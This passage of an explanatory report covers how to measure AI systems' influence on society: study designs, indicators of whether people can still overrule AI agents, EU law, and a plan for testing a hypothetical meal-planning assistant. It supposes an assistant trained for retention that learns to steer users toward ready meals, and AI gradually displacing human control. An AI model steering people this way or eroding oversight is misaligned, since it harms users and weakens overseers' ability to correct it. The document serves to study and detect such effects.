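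Researchers can reduce the problem by randomising whole towns or markets, so that most of the people who affect one another are in the same group. This takes many more participants, because people in the same town tend to be alike and each additional person adds less information. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of unrelated people by dividing the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per town and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between towns. With 100 towns of 1,000 people and a ρ of 1%, 100,000 participants provide about as much information as 9,100 unrelated people.

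A staggered launch can be cheaper, because companies often release products in some places before others anyway. It works best if the company chooses the order at random. If the company starts with the cities where it expects the fastest growth, those cities might have changed more than the others even without the product.

| Study design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Some individuals stop using the system | Effects on those people, and whether they last | How friends, firms and politicians have adapted to everyone else's use |
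| Whole communities or markets get different systems | Effects that spread between neighbours or local firms | Responses by national producers, and small effects if there are few communities |
| Staggered launch | Effects that build up over months, including local adaptation | Effects that take longer than the gap between launches |
| Audit of logged conversations | Rare events, and exactly what the system told people | What people did next, and what they would have done without the system |

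The designs work better together than alone. An audit might find that an assistant often tells people to leave their jobs, and an experiment could then test whether more of its users leave. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't follow a user over time.

None of these designs can easily detect a change that reaches a whole country at once, such as a shift in a political party's tone. To study such a change, researchers need a different comparison, such as the one Shen made between online and print headlines.

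### Can people still overrule the system?

People may still control a system that has a lot of influence, provided they can correct it. The simplest way for the supermarket chain with an AI buying agent to check this is to record the share of decisions the agent makes alone, both by number and by value. If the agent places 95% of orders alone but managers approve the largest contracts, it might control only 40% of spending.

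The chain could also count how often employees overrule the agent. A rate of 1% could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that employees have stopped checking. To tell the difference, managers could slip in some deliberately bad orders, block them before they reach suppliers, and see how many the employees reject. They should also check whether rejections last, because a buyer has little control if they reject a supplier on Monday and the agent orders from it again on Thursday.

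Another indicator is how similar the outputs of different AI providers are. If rival agents would choose the same suppliers, switching AI providers would make little difference. Good agents should agree when one supplier is clearly better, so their agreement is most informative in cases where experienced human buyers disagree.

The chain can run a drill to measure how disruptive it would be to switch off the agent. It turns the agent off for a day and records how long employees take to place the orders themselves and how many shelves are empty the next morning. If ordering took two hours in the first year's drill and two days in the third year's, the chain has become more dependent on the agent, even if the agent never made a mistake.

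Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for a whole society:

- **Economy:** AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; and how much AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are.
- **Politics:** how complex laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; and whether voting and other democratic methods still affect outcomes.

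Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how power moves between these areas, for example through AI's use in lobbying. Some indicators would be hard to interpret, because laws were becoming complicated long before AI, and a film made mainly with AI could still express exactly what its director wanted. The researchers leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and at what point the loss of influence would become critical.

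Attempts to track such changes in 2025 and 2026 covered only parts of this list. The US Census Bureau's survey counts firms that use AI, but not the decisions they delegate to it. The monthly roundup of warning signs by a member of Kulveit's team collects examples rather than measurements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as a conceptual shorthand. The scale also does not show how influence is distributed, so a country where everyone has some influence could get the same score as one where a few people have nearly all of it.

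### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for some of these effects. They must assess systemic risks (Article 34), reduce them (Article 35), undergo an independent audit every year (Article 37) and give researchers access to data (Article 40). The risks include harm to elections, fundamental rights, public security, children and users' well-being. The assessment must cover risks from a service's design and functioning, even if nobody intended them.

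The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT would have to meet these duties by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first chatbot designated under the Act, according to Search Engine Journal (*ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). The Commission classed it as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI says this function has about 159 million monthly users in the EU.

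It is less clear whether the law covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. But they point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. If OpenAI had to assess only the search function, its assessment could leave out much of the personal advice people ask for.

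Article 40 allows researchers vetted by the authorities to request internal data for studies of systemic risk, and allows others, including researchers at non-profits, to collect publicly accessible data from the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Vetted access will probably matter more for chatbots, because most conversations with them are private.

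The EU's AI Act covers the underlying models. Makers of the most advanced models who sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess and reduce four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to advisory influence, but an assistant could make people's choices more alike without manipulating anyone. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* notes that the Digital Services Act's duties don't fully match the AI Act's. Programs that set petrol prices or buy stock for a supermarket aren't large online platforms, so the Digital Services Act's risk assessments generally wouldn't cover them.

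Enforcement has been slow. By 3 December 2026, the Commission had opened over a dozen proceedings under the Digital Services Act, made 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call the Commission too hesitant, and the Commission replies that its decisions have to stand up in court.

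Temu was fined for an inadequate risk assessment, as Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains, so the duty to look for risks has some force. But the later findings against Temu concerned illegal products, which are much easier to identify than a gradual change in what people want. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that the Commission also accused Meta of failing to properly assess the risk of scam adverts, more than two and a half years after opening its investigation.

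Another case, closer to unintended influence, concerns whether personalised recommendations and automatic video playback make Facebook and Instagram too addictive. The case was still open in late 2026, and Meta disputes the allegations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

### A plan for one assistant

Suppose a company is about to launch Pantry, an assistant that plans people's meals and can order the groceries. The company trains it to keep users subscribed. People tend to cancel when their cooking goes wrong, and ready meals rarely go wrong, so Pantry might learn to recommend more of them. Pantry could therefore change the national diet even though the company doesn't want to.

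Before the launch, independent researchers record what the company wants Pantry to achieve and decide what would count as a large effect. Ready meals make up 20% of the country's grocery spending, and the researchers choose a rise of 2 percentage points as their threshold. If they waited for the results, they could be tempted to choose a threshold that suited them.

The first step is to measure performative power. For a small share of requests, Pantry shows its first two suggestions in random order. Suppose users choose a meal 50% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. If a tenth of the country's grocery spending went through Pantry, the company could redirect about 1.5% of national grocery spending by swapping the two suggestions, before shops or food companies adapted.

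To launch Pantry, the company then randomly assigns 90 towns to three groups of 30. In the first group, nobody gets access for a year. In the second, half of the people who sign up get access, and in the third, everyone who signs up does. Researchers compare users in the second group with people on the waiting list there. They also compare people in the first and third groups who never signed up. If those in the third group buy more ready meals, local shops may have changed what they stock.

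During the year, researchers record how many orders Pantry places without approval. They also occasionally add an item that a user has said they dislike, and remove it before payment if the user doesn't notice. After the year, the company pauses Pantry for a month in ten of the towns with full access, again chosen by lot. The pause shows whether people return to their old habits and doubles as a drill for switching Pantry off.

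National food companies sell the same products in all 90 towns, so comparing towns can't show how those companies adapt. The researchers therefore compare new products with those in a neighbouring country where Pantry isn't available. This is weaker evidence, because products in the two countries may differ for reasons other than Pantry.

| What the researchers check | Result that suggests large influence | Result that counts against it |
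|---|---|---|
| Reach | Pantry handles 10% of grocery spending in towns with full access | It handles less than 1% |
| Size | Ready meals' share rises by at least 2 points in those towns | The researchers can rule out a rise of 2 points |
| Adaptation | People without Pantry buy more ready meals too, and food companies launch more of them | Neither changes more than in the comparison group |
| Persistence | Purchases stay different throughout the pause | Purchases return to normal within weeks |
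| Correctability | Users miss most of the unwanted items, and the pause leaves many unable to plan meals | Users notice most of them and cope easily with the pause |

A result of "no significant effect" would not by itself be evidence against a large influence. Suppose the researchers estimate that ready meals' share rose by 0.3 percentage points. If the plausible range runs from −0.4 to 1.0, they can rule out a rise of 2 points. If it runs from −3.0 to 3.6, the study was too small to rule out a 2-point rise or a 2-point fall.

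Even a precise result would apply only to that version of Pantry and roughly that number of users. If the company retrained it, or a rival launched an assistant that also favoured ready meals, the researchers would have to measure the effect again.
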